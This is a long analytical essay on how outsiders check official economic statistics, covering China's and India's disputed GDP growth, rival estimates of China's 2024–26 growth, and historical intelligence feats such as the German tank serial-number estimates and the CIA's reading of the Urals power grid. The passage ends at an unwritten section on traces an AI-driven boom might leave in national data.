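Between 2000 and 2009, the gap between provinces' reported GDP growth and their growth in electricity consumption was about one percentage point larger in years when a new person took either post. The difference remains after controls for industrial growth, income per head and the size of the service sector. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, which use electricity production instead of consumption, show a difference of 1 to 1.5 points or slightly more.

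Manipulation is a more plausible explanation for this pattern than a real burst of spending on things that need little power, because the difference also remains after controlling for construction, one of the most likely areas for such spending. This assumes that officials raised the GDP figures and left the electricity figures alone. If they raised both, the true exaggeration was larger than one point.

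The timing makes this better evidence than a single divergence, even a large one. At the start of 2009, during the financial crisis, China's electricity production was about 10% lower than a year earlier, while the government had just reported GDP growth of 6.8%. But if electricity use mainly follows metals production, as Chen and Batson argue, a slump in smelting could have caused much of the fall while the rest of the economy kept growing.

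For a given rise in electricity use per head, dictatorships report larger gains in GDP per head than democracies do, which agrees with Martinez's results from night lights. Electricity and night lights have different faults as proxies, although differences in industry could affect both.

### India's missing slowdown

Electricity, freight and credit data have also cast doubt on growth figures in a democracy, without implying that officials lied. In 2015 India introduced a new method for calculating GDP from 2011–12 onwards, which drew on the accounts of hundreds of thousands of companies. In *India's GDP Mis-estimation*, Subramanian (2019), a former chief economic adviser to the government, argued that the new method overstated growth by about 2.5 percentage points a year. He stressed that the change was technical. The previous government had begun the work, and the new figures raised growth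 in its last year in office.

Subramanian collected 17 indicators, including electricity, rail freight, credit, steel, vehicle sales and trade. Before the change, 16 of them rose and fell with GDP growth. Afterwards, 11 moved in the opposite direction. Average export growth fell from 14.5% to 3.4% a year, import growth from 15.6% to 2.5%, and growth in commercial vehicles from 19.1% to slightly below zero. Yet reported GDP growth fell only from 7.5% to 6.9%.

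He then compared India with 70 other countries, using this equation once for 2002–2011 and again for 2012–2016:

GDP growth = β₀ + β₁ credit growth + β₂ electricity growth + β₃ export growth + β₄ import growth + β₅ India + error

The coefficient β₅ measures how far India's reported growth exceeds what the other countries' experience predicts. It was 0.2 percentage points in the earlier period and 2.8 in the later one. A combined regression put the increase at 2.5 points, or 3.7 when electricity was left out. India's policy of connecting homes to the grid raised electricity use faster than output, which made the official growth rate look more plausible. Subramanian concluded that India had really grown by about 4.5% a year instead of 7%, with a range of 3.5% to 5.5%.

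The Government of India replied in its *Economic Survey 2019–20*, which ran a similar model on 95 countries and got almost the same result for India, an overstatement of 2.77 points. But the model also showed significant errors in 51 other countries. The results implied that Britain overstated growth by 1.6 points and Germany by 1.0, while Singapore understated it by 2.3. Few people suspect all these countries of bad accounting, so it is more likely that four indicators can't predict a country's growth as precisely as Subramanian's range implies.

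In its survey, the government goes further and argues that growth was not overstated at all. Once its model allows for lasting differences between countries and for different growth trends, the discrepancy disappears for India and most of the others. However, a separate trend for India can also absorb some of the exaggeration the test is meant to detect. When Subramanian added such a trend to a related test of the level of GDP, the estimated overstatement fell from about 19% to 5%, though it remained statistically significant. His finding that growth was overstated is therefore more secure than his estimate of the amount.

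In March 2026 Subramanian, Abhishek Anand and Josh Felman published a new estimate of 1.5 to 2 points a year for 2011–12 to 2024–25. Singh and Sinha (2026), in *What the Data Cannot Say*, a note for the prime minister's economic advisory council, object to its use of correlations. The paper compares 17 years under the old method with 11 under the new one. The standard test first transforms the correlations, and the standard error of the difference is then:

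√(1/(17 − 3) + 1/(11 − 3)) = 0.44

For the difference to be significant, a correlation of 0.40 would have to fall to about −0.4 (Singh and Sinha say −0.5). None of the five main indicators changed that much. Adding or dropping a year or two can also change a correlation a great deal. The correlation between exports and output is −0.15 in the later period, but it rises to +0.22 without 2015–16 and to +0.49 if the two pandemic years are included.

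This is a good reason to distrust the correlations, but it doesn't make the GDP figures more trustworthy. Singh and Sinha themselves calculate that the test had only about a 15% chance of detecting a real change. Adding the pandemic years doesn't clearly improve the test, because nearly everything fell and recovered together then, which would produce high correlations even if ordinary growth were badly measured. In the new paper's comparison with other countries, including the pandemic years lowers India's unexplained growth from 2.4 points to 1.8, which is still large.

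Singh and Sinha also note that the correlations weakened gradually and later recovered. They argue that a faulty method should have caused a sudden and permanent break, but that depends on the fault. Like Maiorano, Subramanian and his co-authors blame the deflator's reliance on wholesale prices, which follow commodities such as oil. This makes real growth look too high when commodity prices fall and can make it look too low when they rise, so the error would come and go. Singh and Sinha accept that the link between oil, wholesale prices and the manufacturing deflator is the paper's strongest result.

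India revised its GDP method again on 27 February 2026. The changes covered price indexes, informal businesses and the use of administrative data, according to *India's GDP debate*, a newspaper column critical of the new estimate. Singh and Sinha agree that the revision addresses several of the paper's complaints. India's growth was probably overstated for part of the 2010s, but the indicators can't show whether the error was closer to half a percentage point or two and a half.

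### Who controls the numbers?

Li's reason for trusting freight and loans applies to the bills, not to the totals that officials publish. A railway can bill every customer correctly while someone reports a false total to the capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has noted that many Chinese industrial firms report their output directly to the government. Figures in physical units can be falsified too. During the Great Leap Forward, from 1958, local officials exaggerated grain harvests. The central government believed them and took its usual share of the reported harvests for the cities, which left farmers with too little to eat and contributed to a famine that killed about 30 million people.

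More recent problems are harder to classify. Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy found that China revised its figures for total credit twice in 2018, but did not carry the revised levels back beyond 2016. The published stock of credit also didn't match the flows that were supposed to add up to it. In 2017 and 2018, the official growth rates for investment differed widely from those implied by the published levels. The authorities reportedly adjusted the growth rates to make them comparable with earlier data, but did not explain how. The researchers had to rebuild both series before using them. None of this proves falsification, but it means officials could change a figure without outsiders being able to tell why.

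A government can also withhold data it finds awkward. Starting in July 2015, China had 15,000 interviewers survey 120,000 households a month about unemployment, and Cai later wrote that the results had still not been published. India's government shelved new employment estimates before Subramanian published his paper. For a state that wants to hide growth, withholding data has an advantage over inventing it, because it leaves no false numbers for anyone to compare.

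Falsifying several series consistently is difficult. If a government lowers its electricity figures, it may also have to lower its figures for coal burned in power stations and coal carried by rail. Because electricity and freight figures overlap, they are poor as separate evidence of growth, but each can be used to check whether the other has been falsified. This works less well for a country that gets its power from dams, reactors or solar panels, because they don't need coal deliveries.

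The safest measurements are the ones outsiders make themselves. In October 2011 the American embassy's air monitor in Beijing gave a reading beyond the top of its scale on a day when the city called the air "slightly polluted". The city measured particles of a different size and had moved monitoring stations to cleaner suburbs, so its readings could be accurate but still misleading.

Ship movements are another source, because large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio and anyone with a receiver can record the signals. Analysts who distrust Russian statistics combine ship locations with satellite data and partners' trade records to track the country's crude oil exports, according to *Measurement Muddle*, from the American think tank CSIS. This works well for oil, which travels in bulk on recognisable ships. But a crew can switch off its transmitter or broadcast a false position,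 and the method misses goods that a country makes and uses at home.

Satellites can also detect gases such as nitrogen dioxide, which power stations, factories and engines give off when they burn fuel. A government can't edit the readings, but it can change how much gas a unit of output produces. If it fits filters to its power stations, emissions can fall while production rises, just as new LEDs can make a growing city look darker. The elasticity used to convert emissions into GDP growth would therefore have to change with every clean-air campaign. A sudden plume over one steelworks is easier to interpret, since it shows the plant is running even if its owner reports that it has closed.

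## Do the checks agree about China's growth today?

The checks disagree. China reported growth of 5.0% for both 2024 and 2025, while outside estimates for those years range from about 2.5% to more than 5%. The economists making these estimates know each other's evidence, but they disagree mainly because each accepts different parts of the official accounts.

*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by US Federal Reserve staff, uses data to the end of 2024 and finds no recent overstatement of growth. Mark Kruger, formerly of the Bank of Canada, built a proxy mostly from other countries' trade records and found slightly faster growth than the official figures show (*Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?*, Yicai, 2025). BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute, puts growth in 2025 about one percentage point below the official rate (quoted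 in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*, 2026). Rhodium Group's estimates are the lowest. Its *China's Economy* (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025) puts growth at 3% or less in both 2024 and 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | What it accepts from the official accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | 5.0% | 5.0% | |
| Federal Reserve staff: Barcelona and colleagues | about 5% | none | The long-run trend in growth |
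| Kruger in Yicai | 5.7% a year from early 2024 to mid-2025 | above 5% | Average growth from 2012 to 2023 |
| BOFIT, quoted by Econbrowser | not compared here | about 4% | Nominal GDP and published price indexes |
| Rhodium Group: Rosen and colleagues | 2.4–2.8% | 2.5–3.0% | Some of the spending and trade data |

### Two estimates that start from official growth

The Federal Reserve economists collect many indicators, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' reported exports to China. They use a statistical model to extract the movement these series share, called a common factor. They take the long-run growth trend from official GDP and use the common factor only to estimate the ups and downs around it.

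On this measure, China's growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then rebounded by about as much, while official growth barely changed. The two growth rates have stayed close since the first quarter of 2020. Barcelona and colleagues give two other reasons to trust the recent figures: official growth is no longer unusually smooth, and strong factory output and exports can explain how the economy kept growing through a property slump.

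The argument about smoothness is weaker than it looks because the economists measure volatility over a moving five-year window. China rose from among the least volatile of 109 economies to around the middle when the pandemic began, and it has stayed there since. But every window ending between early 2020 and late 2024 includes the collapse of early 2020, so the measure would have stayed high even if officials had gone back to smoothing the figures in 2022.

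A more basic objection is that the model, like the China Cyclical Activity Tracker, can't detect a steady overstatement, because the overstatement would be part of the trend. This objection doesn't fully protect Rhodium's estimate, though. Rhodium dates its current dispute with the official figures to the property crash that began in 2021, and an overstatement that starts suddenly is not yet part of the trend. The indicators should have fallen below official growth for at least a few years, and in the Federal Reserve's model they did not. (The San Francisco tracker does point to some overstatement in 2022.)

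How much this counts against Rhodium depends on whether one common factor can still describe the Chinese economy. Since August 2020, residential construction has fallen by more than 40% and property sales by more than 70%, while industrial production has returned to or exceeded its earlier trend. If the factor mostly follows industry, it will miss much of the decline elsewhere. The Federal Reserve economists say that no statistical model can provide a definitive alternative to official GDP.

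Kruger uses less Chinese data. He adds up the imports from China that 102 countries recorded and, separately, the exports to China that 94 countries recorded, then adjusts both for prices and seasons. For services he uses a private monthly survey that asks about 650 companies whether business is better or worse than the month before. He estimates how these three series related to official quarterly growth between 2012 and 2023, then uses that relationship to estimate growth over the next six quarters. The resulting proxy grew at an annual rate of 5.7%, compared with the official 5.1%.

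Kruger fits the proxy to official GDP, so, as he points out, its average for 2012 to 2023 has to equal the official average of 6.3%. If officials had added two points to growth in each of those years, the 5.7% would also be about two points too high.

Suppose officials reported honestly until the end of 2021 and then overstated growth by three points a year. Only 8 of the 48 quarters Kruger used would be overstated, which would raise the average by 3 × 8 / 48, or 0.5 points. Subtracting that from the proxy still leaves growth above 5%, so the calibration can't account for most of the gap between Kruger and Rhodium.

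A more likely explanation is that two of the proxy's three inputs are trade figures and none tracks construction. In 2025 the volume of China's exports grew by about 10% while property sales and new building fell steeply. A proxy fitted to years when exports and construction more often rose together would probably overstate growth in the whole economy when exports boom and construction falls. The services survey can't correct this because it counts how many firms report an improvement, not how large the improvement is.

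### Doubting only the prices

BOFIT accepts China's nominal GDP and published price indexes, and checks whether officials combined them properly. The statistics bureau doesn't publish a GDP deflator (BOFIT 2025), so outsiders have to calculate its change from the gap between nominal and real growth. For 2024, the implied change was −0.8%. If the true change was higher, real growth was lower than reported.

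*In search of fluctuations* (Kerola, 2018) developed this approach and found a slowdown in 2015–2016 that barely showed in official real growth. The current version uses seven alternative deflators. Some apply the price indexes that Chinese officials say they use for farming, industry, construction and services. The others combine many price indexes using principal components, a statistical method that Fernald and colleagues applied to Chinese activity data. BOFIT calculates real growth with each deflator and publishes the average and the range.

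The best objection comes from BOFIT's own results. In the third quarter of 2025, nominal GDP was 3.7% higher than a year earlier and official real growth was 4.8%, so the official deflator fell by about 1.1%. In BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025), average real growth was 3.5% using sector price indexes, which implies that prices rose slightly, and 5.7% using statistical deflators, which implies that prices fell by about 2%. The overall average was 4.7%, almost exactly the official figure, but neither method produced a number near it.

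In the next quarter BOFIT estimated growth at 3.3%, against an official 4.5%, so the gap had grown from 0.1 points to 1.2 in three months. Unstable deflators are a likelier cause than a sudden change in how officials treat prices. BOFIT is open about the uncertainty, and its yearly average is more useful than any one quarter. Even so, "about one point" for 2025 is the middle of a wide range.

BOFIT's estimate would also be too high if nominal GDP were itself inflated. That is Rhodium's main charge.

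### Did investment rise or fall?

Rhodium estimates GDP from what people, companies, governments and foreigners spent. It uses retail sales, budget data, credit, construction and trade to estimate how many percentage points each kind of spending contributed to growth. Most of its disagreement with the statistics bureau over 2025 concerns investment, which the national accounts call gross capital formation.

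| Contribution to growth in 2025 (percentage points) | Official, first three quarters | Rosen and colleagues, full year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and government consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Exports minus imports | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| GDP growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.2 to 2.7 |

China publishes a second measure of investment, called fixed-asset investment, which it compiles from reported spending on projects. This was 11% lower between July and November 2025 than a year earlier, yet the national accounts showed investment adding 0.9 percentage points to growth in the third quarter. Rosen and colleagues at Rhodium write that this "makes no sense". They are using one official series to challenge another, so they need a reason to prefer the one they chose.

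In Yicai's *Q2 GDP* (2026), Kruger gives reasons to prefer capital formation to fixed-asset investment. Fixed-asset investment includes the price of land, which is a transfer between owners and adds nothing to GDP, so a crash in land sales lowers the figure too much. Fixed-asset investment also leaves out inventories and isn't adjusted for inflation, so when prices fall, the same amount of building costs less and looks like a decline. The two measures diverged in the opposite direction from 2010 to 2016, when fixed-asset investment grew much faster than capital formation.

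Rhodium replies that these differences in definition are real but unlikely to explain a gap that opened so abruptly. In *All quiet on the Eastern front*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Kalwasiński (2026) also sees no clear evidence that they mattered much more in 2025 than before. He thinks it more likely that local officials stopped overstating investment in their reports. Beijing was campaigning against excess capacity that year, so officials could present a fall in investment as an achievement.

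If he is right, the fall is partly an illusion. Suppose a county invested 90 million yuan one year but reported 100 million, then invested 92 million the next year and reported it accurately. Published investment would fall by 8%, although actual investment rose by about 2%. This would discredit the earlier figures, but the drop would be poor evidence of weak growth in the second year. Kalwasiński also mentions the less innocent possibility that officials could not let reported capital formation fall because the 5% target would then have been out of reach.

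Rhodium doesn't accept the 11% fall as reported. According to official figures, investment contributed 15.3% of growth in 2025, or about 0.8 percentage points, which Kalwasiński equates with a real rise in investment of around 2%. In the same terms, Rhodium's estimate is a fall of roughly 2 to 3%. Rhodium has other evidence for a decline of that size. New building starts were more than 75% below their 2021 peak, growth in manufacturing investment had slowed from 9.2% to 1.9%, and bank lending was growing at its slowest rate on record. But none of these series measures total investment, so the estimate depends on how Rhodium chooses to weigh them.

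Rhodium also argues that no economy has ever recorded 5% real growth through years of persistent deflation, which China had for ten quarters in a row. This is a reason to doubt the official figures, but it doesn't establish the size of any error. The Federal Reserve economists describe how growth and deflation could occur together: factories expanded with state support and sold abroad while households at home limited their spending, so output rose as prices fell.

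Rhodium's yearly corrections add up to a Chinese economy about 11% smaller in 2025 than the official accounts show, with most of the difference in investment. The earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that growth was understated before 2020 doesn't contradict this, because it concerns different years.

### The figures for 2026

China's official growth was 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3% in the second and 4.5% in the third, according to Li (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Growth over the nine months was 4.6%, within the government's target range of 4.5 to 5%. The second-quarter figure was below that range, so officials are probably not just reporting the target each time.

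BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) gives alternative growth rates of 3.2% for the first quarter and 3.1% for the second. BOFIT's *Slight rise in China's official 3Q growth figure* (2026) puts third-quarter growth more than one percentage point below the official figure. The second-quarter estimates ranged from 1.2% to 4.7%, so at least one of the seven deflators gave a rate above the official 4.3%.

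BOFIT's forecasters don't seem to rely on this calculation alone. In November, BOFIT (2026) predicted growth of around 4% for the year. After quarters of 3.2%, 3.1% and less than 3.5%, growth in the last quarter would have to exceed 6% for the year to average 4%.

In December 2025, Rhodium forecast growth of 1.0 to 2.5% for 2026. It expected imports to stay weak, but they rose by 22.3% in the first nine months of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Prices have also stopped falling. The GDP deflator rose by 1.6% in the second quarter, its first increase in three years, according to a bank's analysis carried by FXStreet (2026). Rhodium's argument from falling prices therefore still applies to the figures for 2023 to 2025, but not to the newest ones.

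The jump in imports is less informative than it once would have been. Chips, computers and computer parts accounted for almost half of the increase in the second quarter, and prices moved sharply. In June the value of China's chip exports was 120% higher than a year earlier, but the volume was only 5.1% higher, so the average value per chip had roughly doubled. Kruger's proxy adjusts exports using a general American price index for Chinese goods. Unless that index captured the change in chip prices, the proxy would count much of the price increase as extra output.

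The two investment measures have moved further apart. Fixed-asset investment fell by 7.2% in the first nine months, while the national accounts showed investment adding 1.9 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 1.5 in the second. Yicai and BOFIT both point to inventories as an explanation, but stockpiling adds to GDP only if the goods were made in China, as when a factory stores products it couldn't sell. When a Chinese company stockpiles imported copper, statisticians add the copper to investment and subtract it as an import, so GDP doesn't change.

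Imported stocks fit the official figures for early 2026 fairly well, since investment's contribution to growth rose while that of net exports fell to 0.9 percentage points, from 1.6 in 2025. Imported stocks explain 2025 less well, because the value of imports barely grew that year. Officials have still not given a good answer to Rhodium's question about investment in 2025.

Energy use doesn't settle the dispute either, because both growth figures imply believable improvements in energy efficiency. The statistics bureau said energy consumption per unit of GDP fell by 3.1% in the first nine months. Combined with growth of 4.6%, that means total energy use rose by about 1.4%. If the economy grew by 3% instead, the same rise in energy use means consumption per unit of GDP fell by about 1.6%.

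Official figures probably overstated China's growth in 2025. BOFIT and Rhodium both think so, and Econbrowser's *Estimates of Q2 Chinese GDP* (2026) notes that the San Francisco tracker also indicated growth below the official rate at the end of that year. The Federal Reserve study stops before the investment figures diverge, and Kruger's proxy relies heavily on exports. An overstatement of about one percentage point is easier to defend than Rhodium's estimate of two or more, which requires a fall in investment that the available data can't establish.

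Specialists still differ by about two points a year over China's growth, though they watch China more closely than any other economy whose figures are in doubt. An economy growing at 5% doubles in about 14 years, and one growing at 3% takes about 23. The disagreement also limits what anyone could say about hidden growth. Kruger's result, read literally, means that China was growing 0.6 points faster than it reported, but nobody treats this as a discovery because the margin of error is obviously larger. If Chinese growth rose by one or two points next year and the government left the increase out of its figures, the true rate could still lie within the range that economists already dispute. A sudden change might show up as a jump in one of the estimates, but the gap between BOFIT's estimate and the official figure moved by more than a point in a single quarter of 2025 with no boom to explain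 it.

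## Have outside checks exposed output that a state was hiding?

Outsiders have exposed hidden output several times, but mostly of weapons and nuclear fuel, and rarely with the methods economists use to check GDP. In the best-documented cases, intelligence analysts estimated the output of a single product from evidence such as serial numbers or power lines. Nobody appears to have caught a state concealing an economy-wide boom.

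### Serial numbers on German tanks

Germany kept its arms production secret during the Second World War, and Allied intelligence agencies estimated it from spies, prisoners' reports and prewar capacity. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began estimating it from the markings on captured equipment instead. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and compares the results with German records that became available after the war.

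The method is simplest if a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies are equally likely to capture any of them. Capturing a tank is then like drawing a random number between 1 and the total, as *How Many Tanks?* explains. The total can't be lower than the highest number captured, and the gaps between the captured numbers suggest how much higher it is. If N is the number of captured tanks and M is the highest serial number among them:

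estimated total = M + (M − N)/N = M(N + 1)/N − 1

In an example from Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016), the Allies have captured five tanks, numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. That leaves 84 unseen numbers below 89, an average of 16.8 per captured tank. Adding this average to 89 gives an estimate of about 106 tanks. Even a sample this small puts a useful limit on the total. If Germany had built more than 160 tanks, the chance of five random captures all being numbered 89 or lower would be less than 5%.

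In practice, each new model started at a fresh block of 100, so many numbers never appeared on a tank, and the simple formula would have counted tanks that didn't exist. Of the Mark II tanks in the analysts' sample, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last quarter. If the factories always filled the first quarter, those 25 tanks were 42% of the average block's total, so the factories used about 60% of the numbers. Gearboxes made a good cross-check because their makers numbered them without breaks.

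| Tanks built per month | Serial-number estimate | Allied intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | about 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | about 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate of tank production for June 1940 was 39% too high, while the intelligence estimate was eight times the actual number. Popular accounts often say that 246 tanks a month were estimated and 245 were built, but those figures are averages over more than two years, so errors in individual months partly cancel out.

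In this case, the check showed that output was lower than the Allies had feared, but the same analysts also found a build-up that the Allies had underestimated. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the US Army heard rumours that Germany was mass-producing its new Panther tank. British and American troops had met only one, captured in Italy, and the Soviet Union had supplied another. Each Panther had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould.

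The older tank, assembled in about March 1943, had tyres from a single plant, with mould numbers running only from 1 to 9. The newer one, from about February 1944, had tyres from three companies, one of which had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce, and the analysts used this to estimate that Germany could build 270 Panthers a month. German records later showed that it had built 276 in February 1944. Germany had therefore concealed the scale of the build-up for about a year, until the analysts examined the tyres. By the end of the war the delay was shorter, and the analysts knew the Panther output for November 1944 by January 1945.

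Germany had to keep marking its equipment because the army needed the markings to trace faults and order spare parts. From 1940, manufacturers had to replace their names with codes, but Krupp's works in Magdeburg reused its old plates, filing off its name and stamping on the code. Army inspectors also kept using the same personal stamps, which linked the coded tanks to the earlier ones.

The method failed when the sample was incomplete. The analysts underestimated assault gun output by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, largely because the people collecting markings had neglected these guns. It also failed when parts were not assembled into finished weapons. From component numbers, the analysts estimated that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal was delaying final assembly.

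### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

The Soviet Union began building its first secret nuclear cities in 1946–47. It put them in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal. By the late 1950s the CIA knew or suspected where several of the sites were, but not how much nuclear material they produced. A plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to measure the sites' electricity use. Soviet censors also treated the Urals power network as secret.

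Lowenhaupt (1967), in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, used a magazine photograph to study the Urals power grid. Reeves found the photograph, which showed the grid's control room, in the popular Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* in August 1958. A diagram on the wall behind the operators showed power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had covered the names and meters and cropped the picture, but the pattern of lines was still visible.

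1. Reeves recognised one power station, a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected.
2. Other Soviet publications said where those lines went, so he could follow them across the board and identify more stations.
3. He checked his reading of the symbols against two power stations that British engineers had visited in 1957. They had 5 and 8 generators, and so did the matching panels on the board.
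4. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.
5. From the lines and generators feeding the plant, he calculated how much power it received.

Reeves also used returned prisoners' reports, pictures from photographic balloons, and about 100 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals. In April 1959, eight months after he got the photograph, he estimated the enrichment plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and its pictures showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. The Soviet Union had kept the scale of the plant's power supply secret for about 12 years after construction began.

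CIA economists were meanwhile trying to reach the same figure by subtracting ordinary electricity use from everything the region generated. Subtraction magnifies errors. If a region generates 5,000 megawatts and ordinary customers use 4,000, secret plants use the remaining 1,000. If each of the first two figures is typically off by 5%, the errors are 250 and 200 megawatts. The typical error in the remainder is √(250² + 200²), or about 320 megawatts, which is about a third of what the secret plants use. Reeves avoided this problem by tracing the lines that led to the plant.

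### The cost of Soviet weapons

The CIA had much more trouble measuring the Soviet military effort as a whole. The official Soviet defence budget for 1970 was 17.8 billion roubles, as Time reported, but the CIA put the true figure at 29 billion. In May 1976 the agency raised its estimate for 1970 to between 40 and 50 billion, according to Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. Its estimate of the share of national output that went to the military rose from under 8% to between 11% and 13%.

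Most of the error was apparently in the prices. The CIA counted Soviet weapons, estimated what they would cost to make in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles. For example, if a tank would cost $500,000 to make in America and the agency assumed that Soviet factories needed 0.4 roubles to do a dollar's worth of work, it would put the tank's cost at 200,000 roubles. If the factories actually needed 0.8 roubles, the tank would cost 400,000 roubles, but the number of tanks would be the same. The CIA attributed about 90% of its revision to such changes in prices and costs, and said that its view of the size of Soviet forces had not changed.

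Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) doubted the CIA's explanation that Soviet defence factories were half as efficient as it had believed. The article's figures imply that the estimate for weapons purchases and military construction in 1975 had risen from 5.5 billion roubles to 21 billion. Halving the assumed efficiency would only have doubled the cost to 11 billion. The other 10 billion could reflect weapons that the agency had missed or whose quality it had underestimated.

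The CIA changed its overall estimate only after two American analysts obtained classified Soviet figures, although outside critics had already been challenging its numbers and Israel had captured unexpectedly sophisticated Soviet weapons in 1973. "I doubt we could ever have caught this by economic analysis," one analyst told the magazine. The correction took time even then, and in a memo about its 1975 estimates the CIA noted that new information on Soviet spending was still under evaluation.

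The CIA had probably underestimated the defence burden for about a decade. Its old figures showed the burden falling by about half between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. A later assessment, *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, found that the burden had stayed between 11% and 13% from 1967 to 1977.

This was hidden spending rather than hidden growth, and finding a secret programme can make the rest of an economy look weaker. A country that devotes more of its output to weapons has less left for civilian factories, and Herbert Block, an economist at the State Department, expected the revision to lower estimates of Soviet growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year.

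The CIA then made the opposite mistake and kept reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that total defence spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. Noren writes that senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted this conclusion, at a time when President Reagan was building up American forces.

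### Brighter nights in Pyongyang

North Korea has published almost no economic statistics since the 1960s, so outsiders have no official growth rate to test. Sky TG24's *Come fa la Corea del Nord a crescere?* (June 2026) reported a South Korean finding that the intensity and extent of night lighting in Pyongyang had tripled in five years. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's GDP grew 3.1% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024, after shrinking for three years.

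The lights seem to imply much faster growth. A tripling is a rise of 1.10 in logs, which at the usual elasticity of 0.3 corresponds to a rise of 0.33 in log GDP, or growth of 6.8% a year for five years. But that elasticity comes from data on whole countries. Gibson and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.1 for small areas in China and Indonesia, which would imply growth of only 2.2% a year. Some of the increase in light may also be recovery, since the comparison starts in about 2021, when North Korea had closed its borders because of the pandemic.

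Pyongyang is also a poor guide to the rest of the country. Williams (2026) explains in *Beyond Pyongyang*, an article for the research site 38 North, that the grid gives priority to the military and industry. Households in larger towns get more power, with Pyongyang getting the most and rural areas the least, though blackouts are common even in the capital. Pyongyang could therefore become brighter simply because the government sends it a larger share of the same electricity. About 60% of the country's generating capacity is hydroelectric, so rainfall could also affect the lights.

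Growth in the North Korean countryside could be almost invisible at night. Many households there charge a battery from a solar panel during the day and use it to run a lamp or television in the evening, and satellites would probably miss such weak indoor light. Comparing Pyongyang with provincial towns and the national total would help to separate growth from redistribution, but it wouldn't capture these homes. After some 60 years of secrecy, the lights support the South Korean view that the North's economy has been growing again, though they can't establish how fast.

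### Income below the aid threshold

Kerner and colleagues looked for under-reported income around the World Bank's aid threshold in two versions of the same statistics, one from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas* and the other from the heavily revised data that the bank now offers online. They found signs of under-reporting in the older figures, though only among countries that depend heavily on aid, and none in the revised figures.

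The evidence is fragile because the result changes somewhat when researchers leave out individual countries. An earlier version of the study, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?* (2014), called the findings "more suggestive than definitive". Knack, Xu and Zou (2017), in *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations*, found no sign that unusually many countries report incomes just below the threshold. Martinez's comparison of lights and GDP didn't detect hidden growth among poor autocracies either. These results may not conflict with the Kerner study, since a test on revised data could miss under-reporting that appeared only in the first release.

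If governments did hide income, routine revisions eventually corrected the figures without any outside check. The concealment would then have lasted until the revisions came, and by that time donors may already have used the first figures to decide which countries qualified for aid.

A government can also ask the publisher of a figure to change it. LSE's *The dark side of sensitive statistics* (2021) gives an example from 1999, after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US Treasury refused to pay reparations but hinted it could get China a favour from the World Bank. China wanted the bank to lower its figure for Chinese income per head below the aid threshold.

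### Electricity and the unofficial economy

Businesses hide output too, often to avoid tax, and economists have used electricity to estimate how much. In the 1990s Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda did this for former Soviet republics, where official GDP had fallen much further than electricity use. They assumed that electricity use follows all production, reported or not, so they used it to estimate total output and counted the difference between that estimate and official GDP as unofficial output.

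Suppose a country's official GDP falls from 100 to 60 while its electricity use falls by 20%. An economist assumes that unofficial output was 12 at the start, which makes the total 112. If total output also fell by 20%, it is now 89.6. Subtracting the official 60 leaves 29.6 of unofficial output, which is more than double the starting figure and a third of all output.

The result depends heavily on the assumed link between electricity and output. A half-empty factory still needs heating and lighting, so output can fall much further than electricity use. If the 20% fall in electricity went with a 35% fall in total output, the total is now 72.8 and unofficial output is 12.8, barely above the starting 12. The economist would have mistaken power used by half-empty factories for a boom in unofficial output. The starting figure is also an assumption, because nobody measured the unofficial economy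 then.

Electricity use can therefore give a rough idea of how much output businesses are hiding, but it doesn't identify the businesses or stop them, and they can stay off the books for decades. A workshop that steals its power or runs its own generator doesn't appear in the metered data.

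## What traces would an AI-driven boom leave in national data?

An AI-driven boom could be as easy to see as a new steel industry or leave outsiders almost nothing to measure, depending on what it produces. The hidden output that outsiders have exposed was mostly heavy physical goods, such as tanks and enriched uranium. AI can raise the output of such goods, but it can also raise the output of software, designs and decisions.

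### Three kinds of boom

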